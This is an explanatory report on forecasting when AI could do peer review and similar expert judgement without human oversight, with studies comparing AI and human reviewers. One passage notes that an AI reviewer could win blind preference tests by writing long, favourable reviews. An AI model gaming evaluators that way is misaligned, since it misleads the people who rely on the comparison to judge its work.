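# Forecasting when AI could do expert judgement work, such as peer review, without human oversight

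## What is being forecast

Forecasts about AI and expert judgement estimate the year in which an AI system could take over an expert judgement task with nobody checking its verdict. In such a task, a trained person evaluates something, such as a scientific paper or a student's essay, and no quick, agreed test shows whether the verdict was right. Peer review is a good main example because researchers have measured how people do it and one large conference has already run an AI reviewer (a system that reads a research paper and writes a review, a score or both) on more than 20,000 live submissions.

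"Could take over" might mean that the AI matches experts in a test, that human checks no longer improve the AI's work, or that some institution has stopped using those checks. A forecast that is good for one of these meanings may be bad for the others.

### How peer review works

Peer review is the critical assessment of submitted manuscripts by experts who usually do not belong to the editorial staff, according to *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*, guidance from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). An editor first decides whether a manuscript is worth sending to these experts. *A billion-dollar donation* (Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe, 2021) estimates that of every 100 submissions, journals reject 45 without review, reject 25 after review and accept 30, but calls these numbers speculative. For each round of review, the editor typically recruits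 two or more referees, whom journals rarely pay.

A referee reads the paper, checks whether the methods and data (or the proofs) support the claims, compares the work with what others have published, and writes comments, often with a recommendation to accept or reject. Estimates of how long this takes vary. The surveys that Aczel and colleagues collected gave typical figures of 5, 6 and 8.5 hours. They settled on 6, which works out at about 130 million hours of refereeing worldwide in 2020. In another survey, reported in *Scientific sinkhole*, the median was 4 hours for a first review and 2 for a second look. These times are all self-reported. Reviewing takes far longer in some fields. Checking a dense mathematical proof line by line can take days, according to Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*.

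Peer review contains at least two expert judgement tasks, writing a review and deciding on a paper, and an AI might become good at them in different years. At journals, editors make the decision. Under the ICMJE guidance, they may accept or reject a paper against the referees' recommendations, may reject a good paper because it does not suit the journal, and have final responsibility for everything the journal publishes. At large computer science conferences, area chairs do a similar job. They are senior researchers who each handle a batch of papers. The NeurIPS organisers told area chairs in *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) that how they turn reviews into accept or reject decisions largely determines the programme.

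### Why a review is harder to check than code

A programmer who writes a function to sort a list can run tests on it and know within seconds whether it passes. The tests may be incomplete, but everyone can agree on whether the function passed them. AI developers can therefore score a model on thousands of such tasks with little effort.

Nothing comparable exists for the verdict on a paper, because a second group of experts may disagree with the first. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, sent 10% of submissions to two independent committees, which reached different decisions on 23% of those papers, as Jayaram and colleagues recount. The conference accepted 22.7% of papers, and two committees accepting papers at random at that rate would have disagreed on about 35% (2 × 0.227 × 0.773). The actual disagreement was closer to that figure than to zero, though it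 fell to 16% when borderline papers were excluded. An AI that disagrees with a committee on a fifth of papers might therefore be worse than the committee, better, or about as good.

The other possible way to judge a paper is to wait to see whether later researchers build on it or find a mistake that invalidates it. That can take years, and a rejected paper may never be tested this way.

Some parts of reviewing have firmer answers, such as whether an equation is wrong. Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), built by Jayaram and colleagues, concentrates on objective errors and suggested improvements, and does not rank papers or give subjective assessments. AI may well match referees at finding broken proofs long before it matches them at judging which correct papers matter. Anyone forecasting when AI could do peer review therefore has to specify which of these tasks the forecast covers.

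### How much authority an AI reviewer can hold

AI can be used at several points in the process, which differ mainly in how much depends on its output. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys 230 publications and institutional records, arranges existing deployments by how much authority the AI has, and warns that competence at one level does not justify use at the next. Jayaram and colleagues propose a similar scale, modelled partly on the levels of autonomy for self-driving cars.

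The lowest level of AI involvement is private feedback to authors. For the ICLR 2027 conference, authors could request one report on a paper from Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) before the deadline. In *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*, Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues promised that reviewers and area chairs would never see the report. Such feedback still changes what authors do. In a randomised experiment on 31,020 preprints, Wang and colleagues found that tailored AI comments raised the rate of revision within a month by 12.55% relative to the control group.

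AI comes closer to deciding the verdict when it helps referees with their reviews. At ICLR 2025 an AI system offered suggestions on 18,946 draft reviews, and referees revised 5,031 of them in response. The system did not write official reviews or change scores. Venues disagree about how much of this help to allow. ICML's *LLM Policy* bars referees from asking a model for a paper's strengths and weaknesses, for an outline of the review or for the whole review, and makes them responsible for everything they submit. Referees may already be using AI more than such rules allow. Jayaram and colleagues cite an analysis by Pangram, a company that detects AI-written text, which classed 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated, in breach of the conference's policy.

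An AI can also write an official review of its own. The conference AAAI-26 had one written for each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review in its main track, for less than a dollar each. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that each AI review was clearly labelled, gave no score or recommendation and did not replace a human referee. Senior committee members could read it alongside at least two human reviews. The AI reviews seem to have changed few opinions. Of the committee members who answered a survey, 13.8% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper, and 55.6% said it had not.

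Scoring and triage let the AI influence the outcome. In Boston University's *artificial intelligence is the future of peer review*, Howard Bauchner, a former editor-in-chief of the medical journal JAMA, argues for an initial AI review to help editors choose which papers to send to referees. *Fighting Fire with Fire*, a 2026 article in *Management Science*, describes a workflow in which an AI is the frontline reviewer, authors can contest its evaluations, and humans oversee them.

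At the highest level, the AI makes the final decision. Jayaram and colleagues suggest trying this first in a lower-stakes setting, a repository that would host only papers that an AI agent had vetted through several rounds of automated review and rebuttal.

Human oversight means that a person, such as an editor or area chair, checks or can overturn the AI's verdict before it takes effect. Oversight can end lower on this ladder than the final decision. If software rejected weak submissions and no editor looked at them, those papers would have no human oversight, even if humans still made every acceptance. Journals desk-reject roughly 45 in 100 submissions, so these would be a large share of a journal's verdicts.

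Conversely, a journal can stop using human referees and still have human oversight. Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’* reports a proposal under which some journals would no longer routinely use human reviews. An editor would judge the paper together with an AI review and the author's reply, and could still overrule the AI. The covert AI reviews at ICLR also had human oversight, since each review still went through an area chair before the decision. Under this definition, an editor who approves everything unread also counts as oversight. That is awkward, and people who write forecasting questions have to decide how to handle it.

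### Parity, readiness and adoption

The parity date is when an AI first matches a stated human standard in a fair test of the task. The readiness date is when removing the human check would no longer make results worse. The adoption date is when an institution first lets the AI's verdict take effect in ordinary use without a human check.

There can be several defensible dates for when AI could do peer review without human oversight, depending on whether the forecast is about when AI matches a human referee, when a journal could drop the referee without loss, or when its rules allow it to. Suppose that in 2026 an AI reviewer finds 80 of 100 errors planted in a set of papers, the same number as a typical referee. They miss different errors, so an editor who uses both catches 92, and dropping the referee would mean missing 12 more. By 2030 the AI has improved so much that the referee adds as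 many false alarms as real catches, and the journal could drop the referee without loss. But the publisher's rules still require a human signature until the board changes them in 2035.

The numbers are invented, but there is some evidence for each gap. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, October 2026) reported that AI reviews beat those of well-paid human experts in blind comparisons. AI therefore seems to have reached parity at one task, writing a useful review of a draft. The result doesn't show parity at deciding what to publish, because the human reviewers worked for a service that advises authors before submission and were told not to dwell on whether a paper suited a particular journal. It also doesn't establish readiness, because the study did not measure whether papers improved after revision or what would happen to science if everyone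 switched to AI reviews.

AI and human reviewers make different mistakes, which is the main reason to expect readiness for unsupervised use to come later than parity with humans. Among the AAAI-26 committee members who responded to a voluntary survey, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had raised concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Because these are opinions from people who chose to respond, they illustrate the pattern but don't measure how much harm it does.

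Adoption also depends on confidentiality, responsibility and governance. Less than four weeks after the date on King and Worthington's paper, Jackson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors at the JCI*, confirmed that two biomedical journals still forbid referees to use AI at all. Their first reason is confidentiality, because a referee who uploads a manuscript shares it, and the journal cannot verify which kind of system the referee used. Improving the AI's reviews would not resolve this concern. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* makes humans ultimately responsible for the accuracy of anything AI helps to produce, which would be hard to reconcile with a fully automatic verdict. Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review*, argue that the legitimacy of AI-assisted review depends as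 much on governance choices as on technical capacity.

Adoption could also come before readiness. Jayaram and colleagues counted a combined 17,051 submissions to three leading AI conferences in 2020 and 45,354 in 2025. An overwhelmed venue could drop the human check while it was still useful.

### What a date forecast looks like

A single year is a poor way to express a guess about any of these dates. Forecasters usually state credences instead. A credence is the probability a forecaster gives to a statement, such as "a given journal will let an AI accept papers without a human check by the end of 2032". A set of credences for successive years makes a date forecast. Here is an invented one:

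| Event happens by the end of | Credence |
|---|---|
| 2028 | 10% |
| 2032 | 50% |
| 2045 | 90% |

The median is 2032, which means the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of happening by then. The forecaster puts 80% of the probability between 2028 and 2045, and the last 10% on the event happening later or never. The range matters as much as the median, because "2032, give or take two years" is a much bolder claim. A forecaster can also coherently give the event less than a 50% chance of ever happening, in which case the forecast has no median date.

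The forecast also implies how the forecaster should update as time passes. It gives a 10% chance that the event happens by the end of 2028. If it hasn't happened by then and there is no other news, the probability that it happens by the end of 2032 falls from 50% to (0.50 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or about 44%.

The usual way to score a credence is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. In its simplest form it is the squared gap between the credence and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For a credence of 70%:

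- event happens: (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09
- event does not happen: (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49

Lower Brier scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast that is certain and wrong scores 1, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Squaring the error encourages forecasters to report what they believe. If someone's real credence is q and they report p, they should expect a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q.

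One way to score a date forecast is to score it at several cut-off years and average the results. If the event in the table happened in 2031, the 2028 entry would score (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 and the 2032 entry (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25, for an average of 0.13. A single result mostly reflects luck, so scores become informative only over many questions. Scoring a forecast that extends to 2045 may take until 2045, and in the meantime readers have to judge the forecaster by their record on questions that have already closed.

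### Where the credences come from

Forecasters draw on past cases, the opinions of other forecasters, and trends in AI test results, which they extend into the future. A widely used measure is the time horizon, which is the length of the tasks an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length here means the time a skilled human needs for the task. Trends are most directly relevant to parity, since they come from tests.

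Past cases in which machines took over a judgement from people are more useful for forecasting adoption, because historical records tend to show when an institution changed its procedure but seldom whether the human check had stopped helping by then. Much of the disagreement between forecasters is over which past cases resemble the new one.

Opinions from surveyed researchers or experienced forecasters can cover any of the three dates and take account of factors that no data series captures. But when asked "when will AI do peer review?", one respondent may think of a test result and another of a journal with no human editor, so averaging their answers doesn't give a date for either event.

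## Wording a question that can be settled

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, listed things that he thought neural networks would probably do by the end of 2025. One entry was "Do better than most peer reviewers", which he gave a probability above 50%. Other people then bet on the forecast and found that they disagreed about what would make it true.

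### The framework behind the forecast

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly human-level ability at most mental work. Ngo proposed measuring it on a scale, though people often treat it as a single threshold. A system is a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. Only the humans have a time limit. A one-second AGI would beat experts at recognising objects in images, and a one-hour AGI would beat them at exams or diagnosing patients. Ngo listed reviewing scientific papers, writing insightful essays and running experiments as one-day tasks.

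Ngo thought the systems of 2023 were one-second AGIs, close to being one-minute AGIs and a couple of years away from being one-hour AGIs. In the comments, Ngo guessed that t might grow tenfold every 1.5 years, which put coherent work over several days six or seven years away. On that schedule, a one-day task looks out of reach in 2025. The two forecasts are compatible, because a one-day AGI has to win at the majority of one-day tasks, and an AI could win at a few of them much earlier. Referees also report spending less than a day on a typical review. But the framework gives little support for the particular date, and Ngo described the predictions as mostly intuition.

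Ngo deliberately left some details open, including how much computing power the AI could use and which experts to compare it with. Ngo expected that an AI able to do a task at all could almost always do it with little computing power, and doubted that the choice of experts would matter much. Ngo's own estimates were mostly nearer two years, but the published deadline allowed 2.75 years because other people would apply different standards, which in effect added nine months for vague wording.

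### The market on the forecast

Jacob Pfau turned the forecast into a market, *Neural nets will out-perform researchers on peer review by end of 2025*, on Manifold, where people bet play money on predictions. A "yes" share pays the full amount if the answer is yes and nothing if it is no, so traders usually read its price as the probability of yes.

Pfau planned to ask Ngo in January 2026 whether AI had overtaken the median reviewer for a recent ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. The question would cover two abilities separately, based on tests Ngo had suggested in a tweet. In a blind preference test, area chairs might rate how helpful anonymised reviews were. In an error test, a person would look for a known major flaw in a paper with the help of either an AI review or a human one. If Ngo thought AI had passed only one of the tests, the market would pay out at 50%. If Ngo didn't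 reply, Pfau would settle the market at Pfau's own credence.

While trading was open, the market stood at 70% at one point and at 73% at another. Because of the 50% rule, these prices can't be read simply as the chance that AI would outperform reviewers. If traders think Ngo will say yes on preference with probability a and yes on errors with probability b, the expected payout is (a + b) / 2, leaving aside the chance that Ngo doesn't reply. A price of 70% therefore fits very different forecasts, such as a 70% chance on each test, or a 95% chance on preference and a 45% chance on errors.

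The *Question writing and submission guidelines* of Metaculus, another forecasting site, include a "Clairvoyance Test" credited to the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. A question passes if a clairvoyant who could see the future could say definitively whether the event had happened. Ngo's original wording fails this test. Pfau's version mostly passes, because the clairvoyant could read Ngo's reply, but only by having traders forecast Ngo's opinion of Ngo's own prediction instead of whether the prediction came true.

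One trader also objected that Pfau had become the second-largest holder of YES shares in a market with a subjective outcome. Pfau replied that Ngo would decide the outcome if possible, and promised to sell before settling the market personally if the price was still between 20% and 80%. Metaculus doesn't let authors settle their own questions. That rule is safer, but an author who is also betting could still gain by how they answer requests for clarification.

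### Typical papers or rare flaws

The main dispute was over which papers should count. A trader called Jacy argued that most papers, even terrible ones, have no egregious technical flaw, so an AI can produce reviews that look as good as human ones without being able to spot such flaws. Jacy thought much of the value of peer review comes from the few papers where a reviewer catches one. Jacy compared such an AI to an airport security machine that always reports "no bomb". The machine is right almost every time, but nobody would say it outperforms human screeners who find the bombs.

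Pfau agreed that this was probably the more important question, but thought Ngo's words more naturally meant ordinary reviewers assessing ordinary papers. That is a low bar. Pfau estimated from a quick look at reviews of rejected ICLR 2024 papers that over 10% made no substantial comment on the paper's content.

Both readings are reasonable, and they can give opposite answers. Suppose a conference receives 1,000 papers, of which 20 have a serious hidden flaw:

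| | AI | Median referee |
|---|---|---|
| Average helpfulness on the 980 sound papers, out of 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Flaws caught in the other 20 papers | 2 | 6 |

These numbers are invented, although the referee's 30% catch rate is realistic. *Keep calm and carry on* describes an experiment in which reviewers for the medical journal BMJ found, on average, between 2.58 and 3 of the nine major errors planted in a paper.

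The AI wins on Pfau's reading because its reviews are more helpful on 98% of papers, but the referee wins on Jacy's reading by catching three times as many flaws. To combine the two readings, someone has to decide how many helpfulness points a caught flaw is worth. The AI is 980 points ahead on sound papers and four catches behind on flawed ones, so the referee is better overall if a catch is worth more than 980 / 4 = 245 points. If 100 of the 1,000 papers had flaws and the catch rates stayed the same, the AI would be 900 points ahead and 20 catches behind, and the threshold would fall to 45. The forecast didn't specify how common serious flaws are or how much harm each one does, and the winner depends on both.

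Jacy assumed that humans were better than AI at catching flaws, which may no longer be true. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the best AI system caught 71. This doesn't settle whether humans are still better, because Litvak did not count false alarms, and a system can catch many errors by objecting to everything.

### Choices that can change the answer

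The choice of experts can make a big difference, though Ngo doubted that it would. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to compare AI and human reviews of papers from Nature and its sister journals. The scientists rated the review by GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, at least as good as the paper's worst human review in 73.4% of comparisons, and at least as good as the best one in 48.6%. A forecast about "human reviewers" could therefore come true years earlier or later depending on whether the writer meant the worst reviewer or the best.

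The human reviewers also need to work without AI, which is getting harder to guarantee. According to *AI's latest casualty*, ICML rejected about 500 submissions in March 2026 because roughly as many reviewers had broken a ban on using AI. Pfau addressed this by using the most recent ICLR at which humans did the reviewing. Older reviews do show less AI use. *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (Plagiarism Today, 2025) reports that a detector marked only 12 reviews in a 2022 dataset as AI-edited. But ICLR publishes its reviews, so an AI may have seen the old ones in training. Using new papers and supervised referees would avoid both problems but cost more.

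The title and criteria should also cover the same field. Pfau's title refers to "researchers" in general, but the criteria cover only one machine-learning conference. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* warns against headlines that overstate or understate what the criteria cover, because many people will read only the headline.

A question about errors has to define which errors count. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used an AI checker on 2,500 published AI papers and found an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, so "a paper with a mistake in it" describes most papers. The kind of error also matters. In Litvak's test, all seven errors that no system caught were places where Litvak had deleted information. A test that only inserted mistakes would have made the AI systems look better.

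It also helps to specify which AI the question is about, because systems differ widely in ability. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in astrophysics and machine-learning papers. The strongest systems found 57–73% of the subtlest errors, while the weakest found under 5% even of the blatant ones. Most forecasters probably mean the best system available, but some might mean the one a typical journal would use.

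"Better" can mean several things even within one study. Kim and colleagues found that 86.2% of GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct, against 92.3% for the best human reviewer of each paper. But 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct, significant and well supported, against 48.2% of the human's. Someone who mainly wants to avoid incorrect criticisms would therefore pick the human, but might pick the AI if they wanted useful comments.

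Blind preference, the first of Ngo's two tests, depends heavily on who is judging. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) padded ten NeurIPS 2022 reviews with useless text to nearly three times their length. Evaluators who saw the padded versions scored them about half a point higher on a seven-point scale than evaluators who saw the originals. Authors scored reviews that recommended rejecting their paper 1.4 points lower than reviews that recommended accepting it. Even without such biases, judges of the same review disagreed 28–32% of the time. An AI could therefore win a preference test by writing long, favourable reviews. Biswas and colleagues found that authors at AAAI-26 favoured AI reviews more strongly than committee members did, so the choice of judges could have affected that result too.

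A question also needs judges, and it is better to appoint them at the start. In 2016 two people bet on whether a restaurant would "regularly" sell a cultured-meat dish for under $100 by the end of 2021. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* recounts that they eventually needed an arbiter to decide what "regularly", "sell" and "restaurant" meant. Manifold's *Will AI Research Be Mostly Autonomous By June 1 2027?* instead appoints a panel of three at the start. The writer should also state what the question is for, since *Systematizing epistemics* recommends using intent to resolve ambiguous wording.

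Ngo may well be right that cost rarely matters, but a cost cap is easy to add and rules out a demonstration so expensive that no journal would repeat it.

Finally, the writer has to choose whether the question is about parity, readiness or adoption. Ngo's wording is about parity. One trader in Pfau's market argued that if AI were that good, notable conferences would already be replacing many of their human reviews. The trader was treating adoption as a test of parity, but conferences can have other reasons to keep their referees.

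### Three questions a stranger could settle

Metaculus recommends replacing a question that fails the Clairvoyance Test with several specific ones. Ngo's forecast could become three, here with an arbitrary deadline at the end of 2029. The parity question might be:

> By the end of 2029, will the largest qualifying test show that a publicly available AI finds at least as many serious errors in machine-learning papers as human referees do, with no more false alarms?

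A test qualifies if it uses at least 200 new papers, half with a planted error that removes the support for the main claim. Some errors must be omissions. The referees have all reviewed for ICLR, work under supervision without AI, and have up to a day for each paper. The AI may cost up to $300 a paper, about six hours of a researcher's time at $50 an hour. The test compares the AI with the referees' average, because each referee would read too few papers for anyone to identify the median referee. This wording reflects Jacy's side of the dispute. Pfau's reading belongs in a separate question about helpfulness, so that each gets its own probability.

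For readiness, the comparison is between an AI alone and the same AI with a human check:

> By the end of 2029, will the largest qualifying trial show that an AI deciding alone makes at most two more wrong decisions per 100 papers than the same AI with an editor who can overturn its decisions?

The trial needs at least 1,000 real submissions to one journal or conference. Three senior researchers, who don't know which verdict came from the AI, rule on every paper where the editor changed the decision. They can skip the rest, because the editor's check didn't change those decisions. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval can be no higher than two. Some margin is necessary because no trial can show that a difference is exactly zero.

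These two questions are void if nobody runs a qualifying study. Without this rule, forecasters would mostly be guessing whether anyone will pay for one. Three judges, who are named in advance and have no money on the outcome, decide by majority whether a study qualifies.

Adoption needs no experiment:

> By the end of 2029, will AAAI, ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS or *Nature Communications* let an AI accept or reject at least 100 papers on their merits under published rules that don't require a person to approve each decision first?

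The list of venues prevents an obscure journal from settling the question. Rejections count, but automatic checks for page length or plagiarism don't. If the rules require an editor's approval, the answer is no even if the editor approves everything unread, because outsiders can check the rules but not whether the editor reads the papers. A right of appeal after the verdict takes effect does not count as a human check. If no venue on the list has such rules by the deadline, the answer is no. AAAI, for example, is still far from qualifying, because it relies solely on humans for decisions at its 2027 conference.

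## Comparing AI reviewers with human reviewers

Since human reviewers often disagree about the same paper, a fair comparison starts with how well experts agree with each other.

### How often experts agree

The programme chairs of NeurIPS 2014 split their reviewers into two groups and sent 170 of the 1,678 submissions to both. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, give the decisions on the 166 papers that completed the process:

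| | Committee 1 accepts | Committee 1 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepts | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejects | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%. When they agreed, it was mostly to reject a paper. Committee 1 accepted 43 papers, and committee 2 rejected 21 of those.

The larger 2021 experiment had nearly the same result. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) analysed 882 papers and found that when one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it 50.6% of the time. If both had decided at random, the figure would have been about 77%. A paper rejected by one committee had only a 14.9% chance of being accepted by the other. The committees agreed least on which papers to select for special presentations. One chose 29 and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

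Journal reviewers also often disagree with each other. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts to estimate inter-rater reliability, which is how far independent experts agree when they judge the same item. The average was 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 means that one reviewer's score does not help predict another's. Studies with more manuscripts tended to find lower reliability, so small studies that report high agreement may overstate it.

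Disagreement between reviewers may have no simple cause that organisers could remove. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews of grant applications to four Norwegian funders. They tested whether disagreement was associated with factors such as the reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to each other, and most of the associations they found were small.

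Much of the disagreement may simply be differences of opinion. Cortes and Lawrence modelled each NeurIPS score as the sum of three parts:

score = quality that reviewers agree on + the reviewer's general harshness or generosity + the reviewer's private opinion of this paper

After Cortes and Lawrence removed the harshness term, reviewers' shared opinion and their private opinions contributed almost equally to the variation in scores (1.28 and 1.27). In this model, the scores of two single reviewers should correlate at 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27), or about 0.50. Cortes and Lawrence consider this consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between the two committees' average scores. But averaging cancels out some of the private opinion, so averages of three reviewers should correlate at about 0.75. A correlation of 0.55 between such averages implies a correlation of only about 0.29 between single reviewers,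 which is close to the journal figure.

### Why disagreement limits any reviewer's score

If two experts' scores correlate at r, an ideal judge who saw exactly the quality that experts agree on could correlate with either expert at no more than √r. The correlation would be imperfect because nobody can predict an expert's private opinion from the paper alone.

The limit is higher when the comparison is with the average of k experts. That average has a reliability of R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). The ideal judge correlates with it at √R, and an ordinary expert from outside the group at √(rR). With the journal figure of r = 0.34, this gives:

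| Compared with | An ordinary expert | The ideal judge |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| The average of three experts | 0.45 | 0.78 |

An AI that correlates at 0.5 with single referees would do much better than a second referee, who would correlate at 0.34, even though 0.5 may look mediocre. An AI exactly as good as one expert would correlate at 0.45 with the average of three experts, and comparing that figure with 0.34 would wrongly make the AI look superhuman.

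The accuracy of predicting decisions has a similar limit. The 2021 committees agreed on 77% of papers. If the committees decided 46% of papers at random and agreed on the rest, nobody could match a committee's decisions more than 77% of the time. If instead each committee departed from a shared verdict on a random 13% of papers, a reviewer who always gave the shared verdict would match 87% of a committee's decisions. Any other pattern of disagreement gives a limit between these two. An AI that predicted one of those committees' decisions with 95% accuracy would therefore probably have seen them already.

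Reviewers can also agree and be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly by accepting the papers with the most references. When they checked citations seven years after the 2014 conference, they found no significant correlation between an accepted paper's review scores and its later citations (0.05, with a standard error of 0.05). Scores did correlate with citations among the rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere. Citations measure a paper's worth imperfectly, but the result suggests that an AI could pick important papers better than referees do and still match their scores poorly.

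### Matching scores and decisions

The easiest way to test an AI reviewer is to run it on old papers and check whether it reproduces the human reviewers' verdicts. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) tested the Automated Reviewer this way. It is part of The AI Scientist, a system that writes machine-learning papers by itself. The Automated Reviewer writes five reviews of a paper and then combines them into a decision, as an area chair would. Yamada and colleagues compared its decisions with ICLR's, and used the agreement between the two NeurIPS 2021 committees as the human standard.

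| | Second NeurIPS committee | Automated Reviewer on 2025 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 66% |
| Share of rejected papers it would accept | 17% | 52% |
| Share of accepted papers it would reject | 52% | 17% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on accepted and rejected papers, so a reviewer who rejects everything scores only 50%. The AI does as well as a second committee by this measure. The 2025 papers are newer than the model's training data, so it can't have memorised the decisions. It scored slightly higher on older papers, at 69%.

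But human reviewers and the Automated Reviewer make opposite kinds of error. At a conference with 1,000 submissions and 250 places, a committee with the human error rates would accept about 250 papers, while the Automated Reviewer would accept about 600. A stricter threshold could lower that number, but it might also change the system's balanced accuracy.

Yamada and colleagues also report a higher F1 score for the AI (0.67) than for human reviewers (0.49). F1 combines the share of a reviewer's acceptances that are right with the share of acceptable papers the reviewer accepts, and it tends to be higher when more of the sample is acceptable. Random decisions scored 0.48 on the ICLR papers used to test the AI, but coin flips would have scored only about 0.34 on the NeurIPS papers used for the human reviewers. Much of the AI's lead could therefore come from the difference between the samples.

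*ReviewerToo* (Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues, 2025) tested a panel of AI reviewers with different personas, such as a theorist and an empiricist. The panel's combined verdict matched the official decision on 81.8% of 1,963 ICLR 2025 submissions, compared with 83.9% for the average human reviewer. The comparison favours the human reviewers, because their opinions help to determine the official decision. The sample was also easier than a normal set of submissions, because it included every paper chosen for a special presentation but only 300 of the 3,115 ordinary acceptances, which are more likely to be borderline.

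The comparison that best accounts for noise comes from social science. The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate working papers and publishes their ratings on a 0–100 scale. In *Just Ask the Model*, Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro the same guidelines in a single prompt and compared its ratings with the experts' on 45 papers. Rankings by pairs of human experts had a correlation of 0.43. GPT-5 Pro's ranking had a correlation of 0.52 with the human average, or 0.44 after a correction for averaging. The corrected figure is about what one more expert would achieve, but the 95% interval for the uncorrected figure is wide, from 0.26 to 0.70. Some of the papers may also have been in the model's training data.

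GPT-5 Pro did worse when Klotzbücher and colleagues correlated the ratings themselves instead of the ranks. It scored 0.34, against 0.57 for pairs of humans. Its average rating was 81, compared with the experts' 74, and its ratings of very good and very bad papers were too close to the middle. This matters a lot to an editor who wants to find the best 5% of submissions. On one criterion, open science, the experts' rankings had almost no correlation with each other (−0.03), so a low score there was not due to a flaw in the model.

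Other comparisons also find that AI reviewers use the rating scale differently from humans. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), human reviewers gave ICLR 2026 papers an average of 4.3, while GPT-5 gave 6.8 and two open-weight models 7.9. Whether AI scores are higher or lower than human scores depends on the model and the paper. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) found that Google's Gemini was generally more generous than the human reviewers, while OpenAI and Anthropic models scored most papers about as humans did but were harsher on the very best. All of these models used a narrower part of the scale than the humans. In *Large language models for post-publication research evaluation* (2026), several models could tell papers that experts had recommended from other papers, but they struggled to reproduce the experts' finer ratings.

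These tests leave out the content of the review. Two reviewers can recommend rejection for different reasons, and one of them may have misread the paper.

### Asking people which review is better

Another approach is to have people compare AI and human reviews directly, ideally without knowing which is which. Gary King and Steven Worthington used this approach to reach the result described earlier, that AI reviews beat those of well-paid experts. Times Higher Education reports that they took 134 human reviews of 124 draft papers and had one of Anthropic's Claude Opus models review the same drafts. GPT-5.5, acting as judge, rated the AI review higher in every pair. Three former journal editors judged ten of the pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time, which would be 26 of 30 judgements if each editor judged all ten.

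The editors' verdict is more persuasive than GPT-5.5's because an AI judge may share an AI reviewer's preferences, but the editors judged only ten pairs. In *The Machine Starts*, Musgrave says the paper is overclaimed and its headline claims are unproven, but accepts that the AI wins on basically every measure in it.

A little evidence suggests that AI judges are a reasonable substitute for human ones. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), GPT-5.5 and 50 computing experts chose the better report from pairs of AI-written research reports. The model agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 58% of the time, as one would expect if the model's judgements were close to the consensus. But the test used only ten pairs, the 95% interval for the 68% figure runs from 54% to 80%, and judging a report is a different task from judging a review.

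Medical editors may also prefer AI reviews. *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions*, by Alahdab, Franco and colleagues, gives preliminary results for five papers submitted to the BMJ. An editor rated 25 AI reviews and ten human reviews on a five-point scale. The AI reviews averaged 4.12 for identifying strengths and weaknesses, compared with 2.70 for the human reviews, even though the models were as old as GPT-4o. These results are only suggestive because they come from one editor and five papers.

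The AAAI-26 pilot collected far more opinions, though from volunteers who knew which reviews the AI had written. The conference's AI system examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code and search the web, and it criticised its own draft before writing the final review. Biswas and colleagues received 5,834 survey responses, 2,009 of them about AI reviews and the rest about human ones. Respondents used a scale from −2 to 2 to rate their agreement with statements about a review.

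| AI reviews did better at | Lead | AI reviews were more likely to | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | 0.67 | Overemphasise minor issues | 0.38 |
| Raising new points | 0.61 | Contain technical errors | 0.22 |
| Improving the presentation | 0.54 | Make unhelpful suggestions | 0.11 |

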